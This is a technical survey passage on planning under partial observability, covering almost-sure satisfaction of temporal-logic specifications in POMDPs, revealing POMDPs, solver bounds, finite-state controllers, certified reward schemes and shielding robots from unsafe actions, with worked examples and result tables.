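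Suppose a robot without sensors stands on a slope, and at each step it may slide into a pit that it cannot leave. The specification requires it to be on the slope infinitely often. The robot will eventually slide with probability one, so it violates the specification with probability one. But after the first step its support, the set of states it could be in, is always {slope, pit}. If a support counts as good when it contains a good state, the robot's support stays good forever, and the specification holds in the model.

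Counting mixed supports as bad corrects this error but causes another. If a dock replaces the pit and the robot must be at the dock infinitely often, the robot succeeds with probability one. But its support remains {slope, dock} forever, so the model reports failure. Both errors come from treating the support as though it were the state. The support stays the same while the probability drains from one of its states into the other.

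For recurrence, a planner can correct this by tracking the true state alongside the support, much as it did for the locked door in the previous section. Another example from Belly and colleagues, restated for a robot, shows why that isn't enough for all of LTL. A robot assembles parts by pushing until a latch closes, but it cannot feel when this happens. Now and then the part visibly falls off and the robot has to start again. The robot chooses when to deliver the part, which is good if the latch is closed and faulty if it is open. The specification requires infinitely many good parts and only finitely many faulty ones.

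After any number of pushes in a row, the support is {open, closed}, so under a policy that depends only on the support, every delivery has the same fixed chance of being faulty. But the robot can satisfy the specification by counting pushes. Before its nth delivery, it pushes until the part has stayed on n times in a row, which leaves a 1/2ⁿ chance of a fault. The sum of these chances over all deliveries is finite, so with probability one the faults eventually stop.

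The robot never knows that it has delivered its last faulty part, and it needs to count higher and higher. If it always stopped at 20 pushes, about one part in a million would be faulty, which adds up to infinitely many over an endless run. Most factories would accept that rate. The general problem is undecidable because the specification distinguishes between a tiny fault rate and one that falls to zero.

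### POMDPs that reveal their state

Belly and colleagues ask how much information a robot needs for the belief-support model to be correct. They define two classes of POMDP:

- In a weakly revealing POMDP, whatever the policy, with probability one the robot knows its exact state infinitely often.
- In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing an observation that identifies the new state for certain.

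The assembly problem is weakly but not strongly revealing. The robot knows its state whenever the part falls off, but no observation directly shows that the latch has closed.

Belly and colleagues sort formulas by difficulty using parity objectives, which can express everything in LTL. Each state of the product has a number, and a run satisfies the objective if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2, a designer can require that if alarms (1) keep occurring, repairs (2) keep occurring too. The assembly problem needs 1, 2 and 3, with 2 for a good part and 3 for a faulty one. The table shows when an algorithm can decide whether some policy succeeds almost surely.

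| Requirement | Any POMDP | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Persistence | undecidable | decidable | decidable |
| Endless alarms need endless repairs | undecidable | decidable | decidable |
| Endless good parts, finitely many faulty | undecidable | undecidable | decidable |
| All of LTL | undecidable | undecidable | decidable |

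In each case that revelation makes decidable, the planner can label each support with the largest number among its states and then solve the belief-support model. This works because a revelation can show the robot to be in any state in its support. If a support keeps recurring under a suitable policy, each of its states recurs too, so only the largest number matters. The method fails on the slope because the robot never returns from the pit.

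Weak revelations can be very rare. In a 22-state example from Belly and colleagues, the robot may have to wait over a million steps for one. Checking whether a POMDP is weakly revealing takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas a designer can check the strong property by examining each transition.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) show in *Revealing POMDPs* that, with strong revelations, an exponential-time algorithm can also approximate the maximum probability of satisfying any LTL formula. In the same setting, they show that if policies can get arbitrarily close to probability one, some policy achieves it exactly. The second result fails for the ordinary tiger problem if opening a door ends the game, because an agent that listens long enough can make its chance of success as close to one as it likes, but never exactly one. In Belly and colleagues' revealing version, the agent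 can wait for proof of where the tiger is. Each time it listens, it gets that proof with probability 5%, the right hint with probability 80%, and the wrong hint with probability 15%.

Whether a robot's POMDP is strongly revealing depends on how its sensors fail. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) describes a system in which each sensor monitors one variable and reports either its exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that they all work at once, so the system is strongly revealing. With three sensors that each report 90% of the time, the robot learns its full state on about 73% of steps. This sensor model is reasonable for dropped messages or a camera that is sometimes blocked.

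The revealing assumption is a poor model of a sensor that gives wrong readings. The doorway sensor's readings never prove anything, so the doorway is not revealing in either sense. Even the one-way sensor from the previous section falls short, because it can prove that the doorway is safe but never that it is dangerous.

The results are still somewhat useful for such robots. Belly and colleagues suggest adding to any POMDP a small, imaginary chance that each step reveals the new state. The extra information can only help, so if no policy succeeds almost surely in the altered problem, none does in the original. A designer can first test the problem as if the robot saw everything, which takes polynomial time, and then run the slower test with occasional revelations. The second test rules out more problems. For example, if a task requires the robot to know its state after exactly one move, a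 robot that sees everything succeeds, but one that sees its state only occasionally may not see it after that move. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a policy succeeds almost surely in the original problem, since the ordinary tiger problem passes both and has no such policy.

All these results treat the surroundings as random. Belly and colleagues prove that almost-sure persistence is undecidable again, even with strong revelations, if the robot faces an opponent that chooses its own moves.

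## Computing policies for temporal-logic specifications

No algorithm can compute the highest probability of satisfying an LTL formula in every POMDP, but a designer still needs a policy and an estimate of how often it will succeed. A common approach builds the product POMDP, which tracks the robot's progress on the formula, and rewards the robot for reaching states from which success is certain. An ordinary reward-maximising planner can then compute a policy. The main difficulty is deciding which states to reward when the robot cannot see its state.

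### Point-based value iteration

In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) first treat the product POMDP as a fully observable MDP and find its end components, which are sets of states that the robot can keep revisiting forever without leaving the set. If the formula is "visit the charger infinitely often", every state in an end component that contains the charger counts as a success state. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a success state, and the run then ends, so without discounting its expected reward is the probability of reaching a success state.

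SARSOP, a point-based solver, then solves the product POMDP by computing plans for a sample of beliefs instead of for every belief. The robot could follow any of these plans, so the best of them gives a lower bound on the optimal value. SARSOP also maintains an upper bound and stops when the two bounds are close enough at the initial belief.

In one test, a rover has to collect a good rock and reach the exit without picking up a bad rock. On a four-by-four grid with two rocks, SARSOP took 0.4 seconds to find a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.744. If each rock is good with probability 1/2, no policy could do better than 0.75, because both rocks are bad a quarter of the time. On a seven-by-seven grid with 12,545 states, SARSOP took 87 seconds and gave a lower bound of 0.979 on the success probability, within 0.001 of the upper bound.

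However, the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. In another test, a drone must cross a grid without a ground agent detecting it. This problem has only 2,402 states, but SARSOP ran out of memory after three and a half hours with its bounds still 0.019 apart. The drone sees the agent only at close range, so its belief usually covers many possible agent positions.

### The trouble with discounting

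SARSOP's convergence proof assumes a discount factor below 1, but Bouton and colleagues set it to 1 so that the value equals a probability. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) shows that both choices cause problems. With discounting, a goal that the robot is certain to reach after n steps has a value of only γⁿ, which is 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and n = 100. Without discounting, the search may loop forever.

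The table shows SARSOP's bounds on a grid problem where the true probability of reaching the goal is between 0.782 and 0.783.

| Discount factor | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 | 0.380 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 | 0.721 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | 1 |

A factor of 0.99999 works well here, but on a refuelling problem with a true value of 0.672, the bounds were still 0.20 and 0.98 after 15 minutes. A designer would not know in advance which factor to use. The upper bounds for the smaller factors are below the true value, so they are not valid bounds on the probability.

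The undiscounted upper bound gets stuck because of loops. Suppose the robot can go back and forth between two beliefs, each with an upper bound of 1. An update sets each belief's bound to that of its best successor, which is the other belief, so both stay at 1 even if the robot can never reach the goal from either. Ho and colleagues periodically reset the upper bounds inside the explored part of the search graph to their lower bounds, keep the upper bounds at its edge, and recompute the values. A loop can then get a high value only from one of its exits. Their solver took 1.4 seconds on the refuelling problem.

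The lower bound provably converges to the true probability if some policy with finite memory is optimal, but the upper bound may never come down. On the largest refuelling problem tested, the bounds were still 0.328 and 0.999 after 23 minutes. The method covers only reachability and formulas that reduce to it, such as those about finite runs.

### The common policy problem

For formulas about infinite runs, the definition of a success state causes a more basic error. Suppose a patrol robot starts in one of two identical-looking corridors. In the first, a charger is to the left and a stairwell is to the right. In the second, they are swapped. The robot must visit a charger infinitely often and never fall down the stairs. If it could see which corridor it was in, it would succeed with probability one from either, so both starting positions are success states. The planner therefore gives the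 robot its full reward of 1 before it moves. But if the two corridors are equally likely, the robot has a 50% chance of falling whichever way it goes.

Zhou and colleagues describe a "common policy issue" that arises when a robot can't tell two states apart and so has to use the same policy in both. Each state has a winning policy, but no single policy wins from both.

The error also removes the incentive to gather information. If the robot has a sensor that identifies the corridor correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it can take three readings, go with the majority, and succeed with probability 0.972. But the planner has no reason to include those readings, because they can't improve a score that is already 1.

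The reward still gives a valid upper bound if the list of success states is complete. A run that satisfies the formula must end up in an accepting end component whatever the robot can see, so the chance of satisfying the formula is never higher than the chance of reaching a success state. The reward does not give a valid lower bound, which a designer needs for a guarantee.

The published tests could not have exposed this. Bouton and colleagues simulated one policy 10,000 times, and its success rate agreed with the lower bound of about 0.90. But the task was to visit two places while avoiding a third, and nothing the robot does after the second visit can undo its success. Another of their formulas, "never pick up a bad rock", does concern infinite runs, but the robot can satisfy it from any success state by doing nothing.

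Even when a robot cannot fully observe its state, it can always check formulas about its beliefs. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) combines conditions on the belief into tasks that a finite run can complete. It solves them with a tree search that converges in probability to the optimal policy.

### Finite-state controllers

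Another way to avoid overstating the probability of satisfying the specification is to fix the whole policy first and then calculate that probability. After each observation, a finite-state controller selects an action and its next memory state, possibly at random. Because the controller determines how every action is chosen, the state of the product and the controller's memory together form a finite Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

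Every run of such a chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and then visits each state in the group infinitely often. The designer can check which groups satisfy the formula and solve linear equations for the probability of ending up in one of them. In the two corridors, this correctly gives a probability of 0.5 for a controller that always goes left and then stays at the charger. The common policy problem cannot arise because the calculation follows the controller's own actions from every possible state.

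Finding a good controller is harder than checking one. Rangoli Sharan and Joel Burdick applied finite-state controllers to LTL specifications in 2014, and later worked with Mohamadreza Ahmadi on a method that adds memory incrementally. They divide the controller's memory into a transient part and a steady part, and the controller can never return to the transient part after entering the steady one. Once the controller is in the steady part and the robot has visited a state in the automaton's Repeat set, the probability of a later visit to the Avoid set must be zero. The algorithm maximises the discounted number of visits to Repeat under that constraint.

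The method improves the controller one memory state at a time, using a relaxed version of an optimisation problem that is too hard to solve exactly. When no single change helps, it looks for beliefs where one more step of planning would increase the value, and adds new memory states for them. In one test, a robot on a small grid has to reach a certain cell and stay there while avoiding another. The robot has to find the top edge of the grid before it can safely move along that edge. The initial controller moves the robot at random, and the expected reward rises with each round of changes.

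A controller can gain reward by visiting Repeat more often in runs that already succeed, without raising the probability of satisfying the formula. The rule about Avoid can exclude controllers that would have worked, because it applies even to Repeat states that the controller never visits in its steady part. When the algorithm stops, the designer can calculate the exact probability that the controller it found satisfies the formula, but not how much better another controller might be.

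### What finite memory gives up

Restricting a robot to finite-state controllers, however large, can reduce its probability of success to zero. This happens to the assembly robot in the previous section, which has to count higher and higher to satisfy its specification. No algorithm can determine in general how much memory a task needs.

With a fixed amount of memory, the search at least terminates. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) simplifies the search by building the memory into the states of the POMDP, so that the solver only has to choose one action for each observation.

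When the specification is only to stay safe, a finite-state controller can do almost as well as any policy. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* proves that if some policy stays safe for ever with probability greater than α, then so does some finite-state controller, as long as the robot can recognise unsafe states when it enters them. The proof uses the fact that almost every run that stays safe for ever reaches a belief from which the robot can guarantee its safety. The controller copies the original policy for a fixed number of steps, long enough for more than a fraction α of all runs to reach such a belief. After that it only has to remember the belief support. Copying the policy may still take a lot of memory, because the controller has to distinguish all the histories up to that point.

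The same paper introduces CPLUS, which builds a controller by questioning an online planner:

1. Ask the planner which action it would take after various short histories, and build the smallest controller that fits the answers.
2. Use a model checker to calculate the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If this is above the threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise, take a set of unsafe runs from the model checker and look for a point where the controller and the planner disagree. Add the planner's answer and build a new controller.

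In one example, a robot has to stay safe with probability above 0.7 on a grid four cells wide, where each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves it where it was. The planner initially recommends going right, so the first controller always goes right. Model checking shows that four successful moves in a row would take the robot off the grid, and that this alone has probability 0.66. The next controller has four memory states. It goes right three times and then moves up and down a safe column, which keeps the robot safe if none of the first three moves fails. This has probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

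Because the model checker tests the finished controller, the planner's mistakes can prevent CPLUS from finding a controller but cannot make the certificate wrong. On a hallway task where the robot has to go right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds. PAYNT, which tries controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. On random grids where one memory state was usually enough, PAYNT took about a hundredth of a second or less, while CPLUS often failed. With a threshold of 0.5, PAYNT solved four of the five largest grids and CPLUS solved none. CPLUS handles safety, reach-avoid tasks and reaching a goal before a deadline, but not recurrence or persistence.

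### Rewarding only certified success

Zhou and colleagues return to online planning with rewards, and cover all of LTL. They replace success states with sets of states from which one policy is sure to succeed. Their method has five steps:

1. Find the accepting end components of the product as if the robot could see its state, and keep only the belief supports that contain at least one of their states. This leaves out supports that are not needed for a certificate.
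2. Among the remaining supports, find groups that the robot can keep moving around in for ever. Check each group by tracking the true state alongside the support. If every combination of state and support can lead to an accepting loop, every support in the group is a certified winning support. A policy that looks only at the support then satisfies the formula with probability one from any state in it.
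3. Give each belief b the reward

   R(b) = max b(Θ)

   where Θ ranges over the certified supports contained in the support of b, and b(Θ) is the total probability of the states in Θ. If there are none, the reward is zero.
4. Search for actions that lead to beliefs with a high reward, using a modified version of POMCP.
5. When the search finds nothing better than the current reward, switch to the verified policy for the best Θ.

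In the corridor example, each starting position is a certified support by itself, but the two together are not. A belief that assigns probability 0.7 to one position and 0.3 to the other therefore has a reward of 0.7, whereas the older method would give it 1. At equal odds the reward is 0.5. Three sensor readings raise its expected value to 0.972, which gives the planner a reason to take readings before acting.

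Ordinary POMCP gives rewards to individual particles, but this reward depends on the whole belief. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the planner compute the exact support from the history and store it at each node of the search tree. For each certified support Θ inside the stored support, they add an action that means "stop here and commit to Θ". A simulated run that commits scores 1 if its particle is in Θ and 0 otherwise, so the average score estimates b(Θ). The search can then compare committing now with committing later. In one of their examples, committing immediately has a value of 0.1, but committing after one more action has a value of 0.73 because more of the probability is then in the certified support.

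### Why the reward is a lower bound

When the robot commits to Θ, its true state is in Θ with probability b(Θ), and in that case the verified policy satisfies the formula with probability one. The calculation counts all other runs as failures, although some may still satisfy the formula, so the true probability of success is at least b(Θ). Averaging this bound over all the beliefs at which the robot might commit gives a lower bound for the whole plan, and therefore also for the best possible policy.

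The argument holds only if the probabilities are exact. During a run, the planner estimates b(Θ) from particles, so the result has some sampling error, although the support is exact.

The bound can also be far too low, because it counts only success that a support-based policy can guarantee. For the assembly robot it would be zero, because a support does not record the number of pushes. A plan that searches to a fixed depth and then follows a support-based policy needs only finite memory, as do the finite-state controllers that Zhou and colleagues criticise for their limited memory. The plan's practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to choose beforehand how much memory to use.

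They compare the methods on a small problem in which the robot must visit either of two states infinitely often and avoid two others. The only certified support is a single state, s₈. Their planner finds a sequence of five moves that leaves the robot in s₈ with probability 0.8 and in a forbidden state with probability 0.2. It then commits to s₈, which gives a certified probability of 0.8.

The success-state method of Bouton and colleagues reports a probability of 1 for the same problem, but its policy achieves 0. The method stops planning when the robot reaches the other target state, s₃, because a robot that could see its state would be sure to succeed from there. The policy therefore has no useful plan after s₃, and the method never evaluates the move to the left that the successful route requires. A deterministic controller with one memory state also achieves 0, but it is a weak baseline,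 since a controller with seven memory states could carry out the successful plan of five fixed moves followed by two alternating ones.

### Results on larger problems

Zhou and colleagues tested their planner on three standard problems. In Hallway, a robot with an unreliable wall sensor moves around an office. Rock Sample has two rocks of unknown quality, and in Grid each move fails with probability 0.2. The table gives the probability they report for each problem size.

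| Problem and sizes | Task | Probability, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two maps | Reach A, never enter B | 0.254, 0.247 |
| Hallway, two maps | Reach C and stay there | 0.707, 0.464 |
| Rock Sample, 4, 5 and 7 cells wide | Sample a good rock, then exit, and avoid bad rocks | 0.453, 0.326, 0.180 |
| Rock Sample, 4, 5 and 7 cells wide | Reach a good rock and stay there | 0.469, 0.455, 0.003 |
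| Grid, 10, 50, 100 and 120 cells wide | Reach goal 1, avoid traps | 0.689, 0.334, 0.272, 0.000 |
| Grid, 10, 50, 100 and 120 cells wide | Visit goal 1 infinitely often, avoid traps | 0.726, 0.530, 0.308, 0.058 |
| Grid, 10, 50, 100 and 120 cells wide | After any visit to goal 2, reach goal 1, and avoid traps | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The largest product has 43,200 states. Computing the certified supports took at most 191 seconds and the search took at most 184 seconds, both on a single processor thread.

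The near-zero figures on the largest models are probably due more to the search than to the tasks, as two of the Grid tasks show. Any run that visits goal 1 infinitely often also reaches it once, so the best probability of reaching it must be at least as high as the best probability of visiting it infinitely often. Yet the reported figure for reaching it is lower at every grid size. On the grid 50 cells wide, a policy that visits goal 1 infinitely often with probability 0.530 would reach it with at least that probability, but the planner reports only 0.334 for reaching it. Likewise, the 0.000 reported on the largest grid should be at least 0.058.

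Zhou and colleagues attribute this reversal to the size of the automata. The automaton for reaching goal 1 has three states and the one for visiting it infinitely often has two, so the easier task has a larger product and needs more simulations and a deeper search.

Long tasks are especially difficult because the reward is zero until a simulated run reaches a belief that contains a certified support. If no run gets that far, every action has the same score and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The planner used 30,000 simulated runs per decision, each limited to 200 steps, or 250 on the largest grid. Crossing that grid between opposite corners takes 238 successful moves, or about 298 attempts on average at a failure rate of 0.2. If the goal is that far away, even a run that heads straight for it will almost never arrive within the limit, and runs that choose actions at random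 will do much worse.

The last Grid task does not have this difficulty because the robot can satisfy it without visiting either goal. The planner returns a probability of 1 after a quarter of a second at every size, so the starting belief is evidently already certified. The robot can therefore avoid the traps forever with probability 1, so the traps are not what makes the other two tasks hard.

Rock Sample is harder to diagnose. The reported probability of staying at a good rock falls from 0.455 to 0.003 as the grid grows from five cells wide to seven. Nothing about the task suggests that the true probability should fall so sharply, since even the largest grid still has two rocks and is small enough that a robot should have plenty of time to reach one.

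The designer therefore can't tell from a certified value of zero whether the task is impossible or the search was too short. An upper bound would help, and the older success-state reward can still provide one. If that bound is also low, more simulations won't help, and the designer has to change the task or improve the sensors.

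## Blocking unsafe actions during online planning

A shield leaves the search for a good plan to an ordinary planner, such as POMCP, and removes only the actions that could break the specification. The planner chooses among the rest. To enforce an almost-sure reach-avoid specification, a shield needs a winning region W, which the designer computes before the run. If the robot's belief support is B, the shield allows the actions

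χ(B) = { a : every support that could follow a from B is in W }

Each possible observation has one such support. Sheng and colleagues store only W and test each action when the planner reaches it.

Some planners instead enforce safety through a constraint inside the optimisation. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that planners which adjust a penalty weight on cost as they search, such as CC-POMCP, satisfy their constraint only in the limit of infinite time, so a search that stops early may choose an action that violates it. A shield's test does not depend on the search, so a poor planner may waste the robot's time but does not make it less safe. The designer can also change the reward or replace the planner without recomputing W. However, this shield rejects every action that carries any risk, whereas a chance constraint lets the planner accept a small risk where it gains the most reward.

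In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) apply shields to black-box machine-learned controllers. The shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces it only if that action could take the robot to a state from which safety is no longer guaranteed.

### Why a shielded robot stays safe

The safety argument has three premises:

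1. The robot starts in the region. The support of its first belief must be in W, because from anywhere else no policy is known to be safe. The robot at the doorway fails this test if its only goal is the far side and its sensor can be wrong in both directions.
2. The shield checks every support that could follow an action, and blocks the action if even one of them is outside W. Since each support in W has a winning policy that stays in W, at least one action always passes.
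3. The model includes every transition and observation that can really happen. If it leaves one out, the robot may be in a state that its computed support does not contain.

If all three hold, then after every step the support contains the robot's true state and is in W. No support in W contains an unsafe state, so the robot never enters one.

This argument does not show that the robot will reach the goal. As the corridor with stairs at both ends showed, a robot can stay in a productive winning region forever without reaching the goal, although Sheng and colleagues write that staying in one guarantees the whole specification. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that a shield cannot itself force a robot to visit the goal. Choosing at random among the allowed actions would be enough to get it there, but POMCP takes the action with the highest estimated value, so whether the robot arrives depends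 on the reward and the quality of the search.

### The slippery grid

Sheng and colleagues' main example is the slippery grid where a robot using ordinary POMCP drove into an obstacle. The six-by-six grid is divided into four rooms connected by doors. The robot starts at g₁₁, the top-left cell, and has to reach a flag at g₆₆ without entering the obstacles at g₁₅, g₂₁, g₃₄ and g₆₂. A move can take it one or two cells.

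After one move east, the robot's sensor reports g₁₃, but its particles include both g₁₂ and g₁₃. Another move east could take it to g₁₃, g₁₄ or the obstacle at g₁₅. Ordinary POMCP may still choose this move because the penalty for a collision is small. The shield removes it regardless of the penalty because it could lead to an obstacle, so the robot must choose another action.

### Pruning before the search or during it

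The simpler way to shield POMCP is to prune the tree at its root. Before each search, the planner simulates every action from every particle in the current belief, collects the possible next states, and removes any action that could lead outside W. It then searches as usual.

Shielding only the robot's next action protects that action, but the simulated runs can still pass through obstacles from the second step onwards. The planner may therefore rate an action highly because it leads to a shortcut that the shield will block one step later. This can happen again on the next turn, so the robot may stay near the shortcut instead of taking the long way round.

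The second method also checks actions inside the simulations. Whenever a simulated run produces a new state, the planner adds it to the particles at that point in the tree and tests whether the enlarged set is still in W. If not, it removes the action that led there. On the slippery grid, the planner removes the move east after a single run that starts at g₁₃, moves east and lands on g₁₅. It then estimates the values of the remaining actions from simulated runs that the shield would mostly allow.

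The check is weaker deeper in the tree, where a node may hold only a few particles. Any subset of a winning support is also winning, so a set with missing states passes more easily. This only distorts the estimated values deep in the tree, but at the root it could let an unsafe action through, so Sheng and colleagues' guarantee for root pruning requires enough particles.

### One region for the map or one for each room

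Computing W for a large model can take too long, so Sheng and colleagues also compute it in parts. On the slippery grid, each room becomes a small POMDP of its own. The model of the first room contains its nine cells and the four cells in neighbouring rooms that a move could reach, where the small model simply stops. The algorithm works backwards from the flag:

1. Compute the winning region of the fourth room, which contains the flag.
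2. Take a neighbouring room, and treat the cells through which it leads into an already winning part of the next room as its goals. For the second room these are g₄₆ and g₅₆.
3. Compute that room's winning region. If its goals have changed, put its own neighbours back in the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty, and combine the regions.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the combined region is a productive winning region for the whole map. From any support in it, some path leads to one of the current room's goals. That goal is winning in the next room, so the path can continue from room to room until it reaches the flag.

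However, the combined region can be smaller than the global one. In a second grid, the robot is at g₁₄, just inside the second room. A move east could overshoot into an obstacle at g₁₆, and a move south will probably hit one at g₂₄. But the robot can go back west into the first room and try again. From g₁₃, a move east takes it to g₁₄ with probability 0.8 and to g₁₅, a winning position, with probability 0.2. If the robot keeps trying, it reaches g₁₅ with probability one, so the global region contains g₁₄.

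The room-by-room method rejects g₁₄ because this plan crosses the border repeatedly. In the first room, g₁₂ and g₁₃ are winning only if g₁₄ is, since a move east may end in g₁₄. In the second room, g₁₄ is winning only if g₁₂ and g₁₃ are. The algorithm adds only positions that lead to ones it has already accepted, so it never adds any of the three.

Carr and colleagues combine their regional shields in another way. If the robot could be in either of two regions, they split the support by region and permit only the actions that both regions' shields allow. They prove that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, but there may be no permitted action. In the corridor, a robot in square 1 can safely go only right and a robot in square 4 only left, so if the robot could be in either square, the shields for the two halves have no allowed action in common.

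Dividing the problem saves a lot of time on larger maps. For an obstacle grid with 101 states, Carr and colleagues computed one global shield in 598 seconds and the separate shields in 55 seconds. With 401 states, the global computation timed out and the separate shields took about 27 minutes. On the smallest grid, with 37 states, dividing the problem took slightly longer.

### What shielding did to safety and reward

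Sheng and colleagues compared their four combinations with ordinary POMCP on nine problems, with ten runs of each method. The planner used 40,000 simulated runs per decision, and computing winning regions was limited to one hour. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1,000 in every problem. In the table, "root" means pruning before the search and "inside" means checking during simulations. The last five columns give the average return, and a dash marks a time-out.

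| Problem | States | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | No shield | Global, root | Global, inside | By parts, root | By parts, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6 cells wide | 37 | 1.0 | 979 | 930 | 968 | 922 | 969 |
| Obstacles, 8 | 65 | 2.0 | 972 | 977 | 980 | 963 | 980 |
| Obstacles, 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling, 6 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
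| Refuelling, 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuelling, 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 6 | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks, 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

The shielded robots never entered an unsafe state in 300 runs. Without a shield, the robot entered unsafe states in every problem. The very high counts of unsafe states in the refuelling problems probably come from robots that ran out of power and were counted as unsafe at every step afterwards.

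Sheng and colleagues call the shield's effect on planning time negligible, and it was small in absolute terms. Each decision took 0.12 to 1.41 seconds with a shield and 0.09 to 1.54 seconds without one. But on the largest obstacle grid, checking inside the simulations raised the time from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds. In the smallest refuelling problem, the shield made planning faster because it left fewer branches to search. Most of the winning regions took only a few seconds to compute, but the global computation timed out on the three problems marked with dashes.

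Root pruning sharply reduced returns in the harder problems. On the middle refuelling grid, the average return fell from 742 to about −260, which suggests that most of the robots stayed safe but never reached the target, an outcome the premises allow. Checking inside the simulations with the global region raised the return on the same grid to 905, which was higher than with no shield. This method avoided large drops in return everywhere except on the largest rock problem, where the return fell from 1,008 to 540. Sheng and colleagues do not explain that drop. The smaller region could be responsible, or the search may have found few safe routes because the model was so large.

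With only ten runs of each method, small differences in the table mean little. For example, on the smallest refuelling grid, root pruning scored 796 with the global region and 913 with the combined one, although the global region should be at least as permissive. This difference is probably due to chance.

### Rules written by experts

Sometimes designers cannot compute a winning region, or it would be too restrictive. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, instead build a shield from an expert's rules. In one of their examples, a robot drives along a path of eight segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot gets noisy readings of the obstructions and chooses one of three speeds. Only the slowest speed rules out collisions, so a shield that allowed no risk would keep the robot at that speed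 for the whole trip.

The expert writes a rule template with the numbers left open, such as "go fast if the segment is clear with probability at least x₁, or heavily obstructed with probability at most x₂". The expert may also require, for instance, that x₁ be at least 0.9. A solver then chooses the values that make the rule agree with as many decisions as possible in recorded runs of POMCP. The method tolerates mistakes in these runs because the rule does not have to match every decision.

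In Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, the solver set the rule's thresholds to 0.910 and 0.011 for one set of runs. Of 3,500 decisions, 33 did not match the resulting rule. Most of these were close to the thresholds, but in two of the worst cases the robot had moved fast with almost no information about how obstructed the segment was.

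During a run, the shield allows an action if no rule covers it, if the current belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is close to one that does. If no action qualifies, the robot takes a default action that the expert considers safe, such as listening in the tiger problem. Like root pruning, the shield checks only the first action of each simulated run.

The table gives some of the results. The "setting" is the constant c in POMCP's search formula, which Mazzi and colleagues set too low in some tests to produce a faulty planner. The tiger results come from 1,000 runs for each setting and the others from 100.

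| Problem | Setting | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Choosing a speed | 103 (correct) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Choosing a speed | 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| Managing a battery | 60 (correct) | 46.8 | 48.8 | 6 |
| Managing a battery | 5 | 30.3 | 42.5 | 155 |

In the tiger problem, the shield restored the best possible return even though the solver had fitted the shield's thresholds to runs of the faulty planner. The shield can also save computing time. On a version of RockSample, a shielded planner with 2,048 particles got a return of 10.25 in 2.4 seconds, while an unshielded one needed 4,096 particles and 4.1 seconds to get 10.21. However, these results compare returns rather than safety, and with the correct setting the unshielded robot had no collisions in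 100 runs of the speed problem, so the tests mainly show that expert rules can correct a badly tuned planner.

The thresholds give a much weaker guarantee than a winning region does. They describe what the planner usually did, and nobody has proved that following them keeps the robot safe. Tolerating near misses weakens the guarantee further. Mazzi and colleagues measure the distance between beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1 and accept any belief within 0.1 of one that satisfies the rule. With two possible states, a rule that requires 90% confidence can then admit a belief of about 80%.

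The 2023 version adds an explicit limit on risk. The probability of a collision at high speed is

0.028 p₀ + 0.11 p₁ + 0.25 p₂

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The expert requires this risk to be below 0.05. But the solver checks the requirement only for a belief that sits exactly on both thresholds, while the rule lets the robot go fast if either condition holds. A robot that is certain the segment is lightly obstructed satisfies the second condition, since p₂ is zero, and can go fast with a collision risk of 0.11. Joining the two conditions with "and" would close this loophole.

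Even a correct limit of this kind covers only one decision at a time, so the risk can add up over a trip. An expert can write a rule that looks further ahead. For the battery problem, Mazzi and colleagues require the robot to recharge if its chance of reaching the next station is too low, but the expert has to work out that chance by hand for each distance between stations.

### Sensors that rule out too little

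A support-based shield works badly if the sensors rarely rule out a state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) show this in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* with a model of an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera and a neural network. The network confuses positions so often that no support is winning, so the first premise of the safety argument fails and the shield blocks almost every run from the first step.

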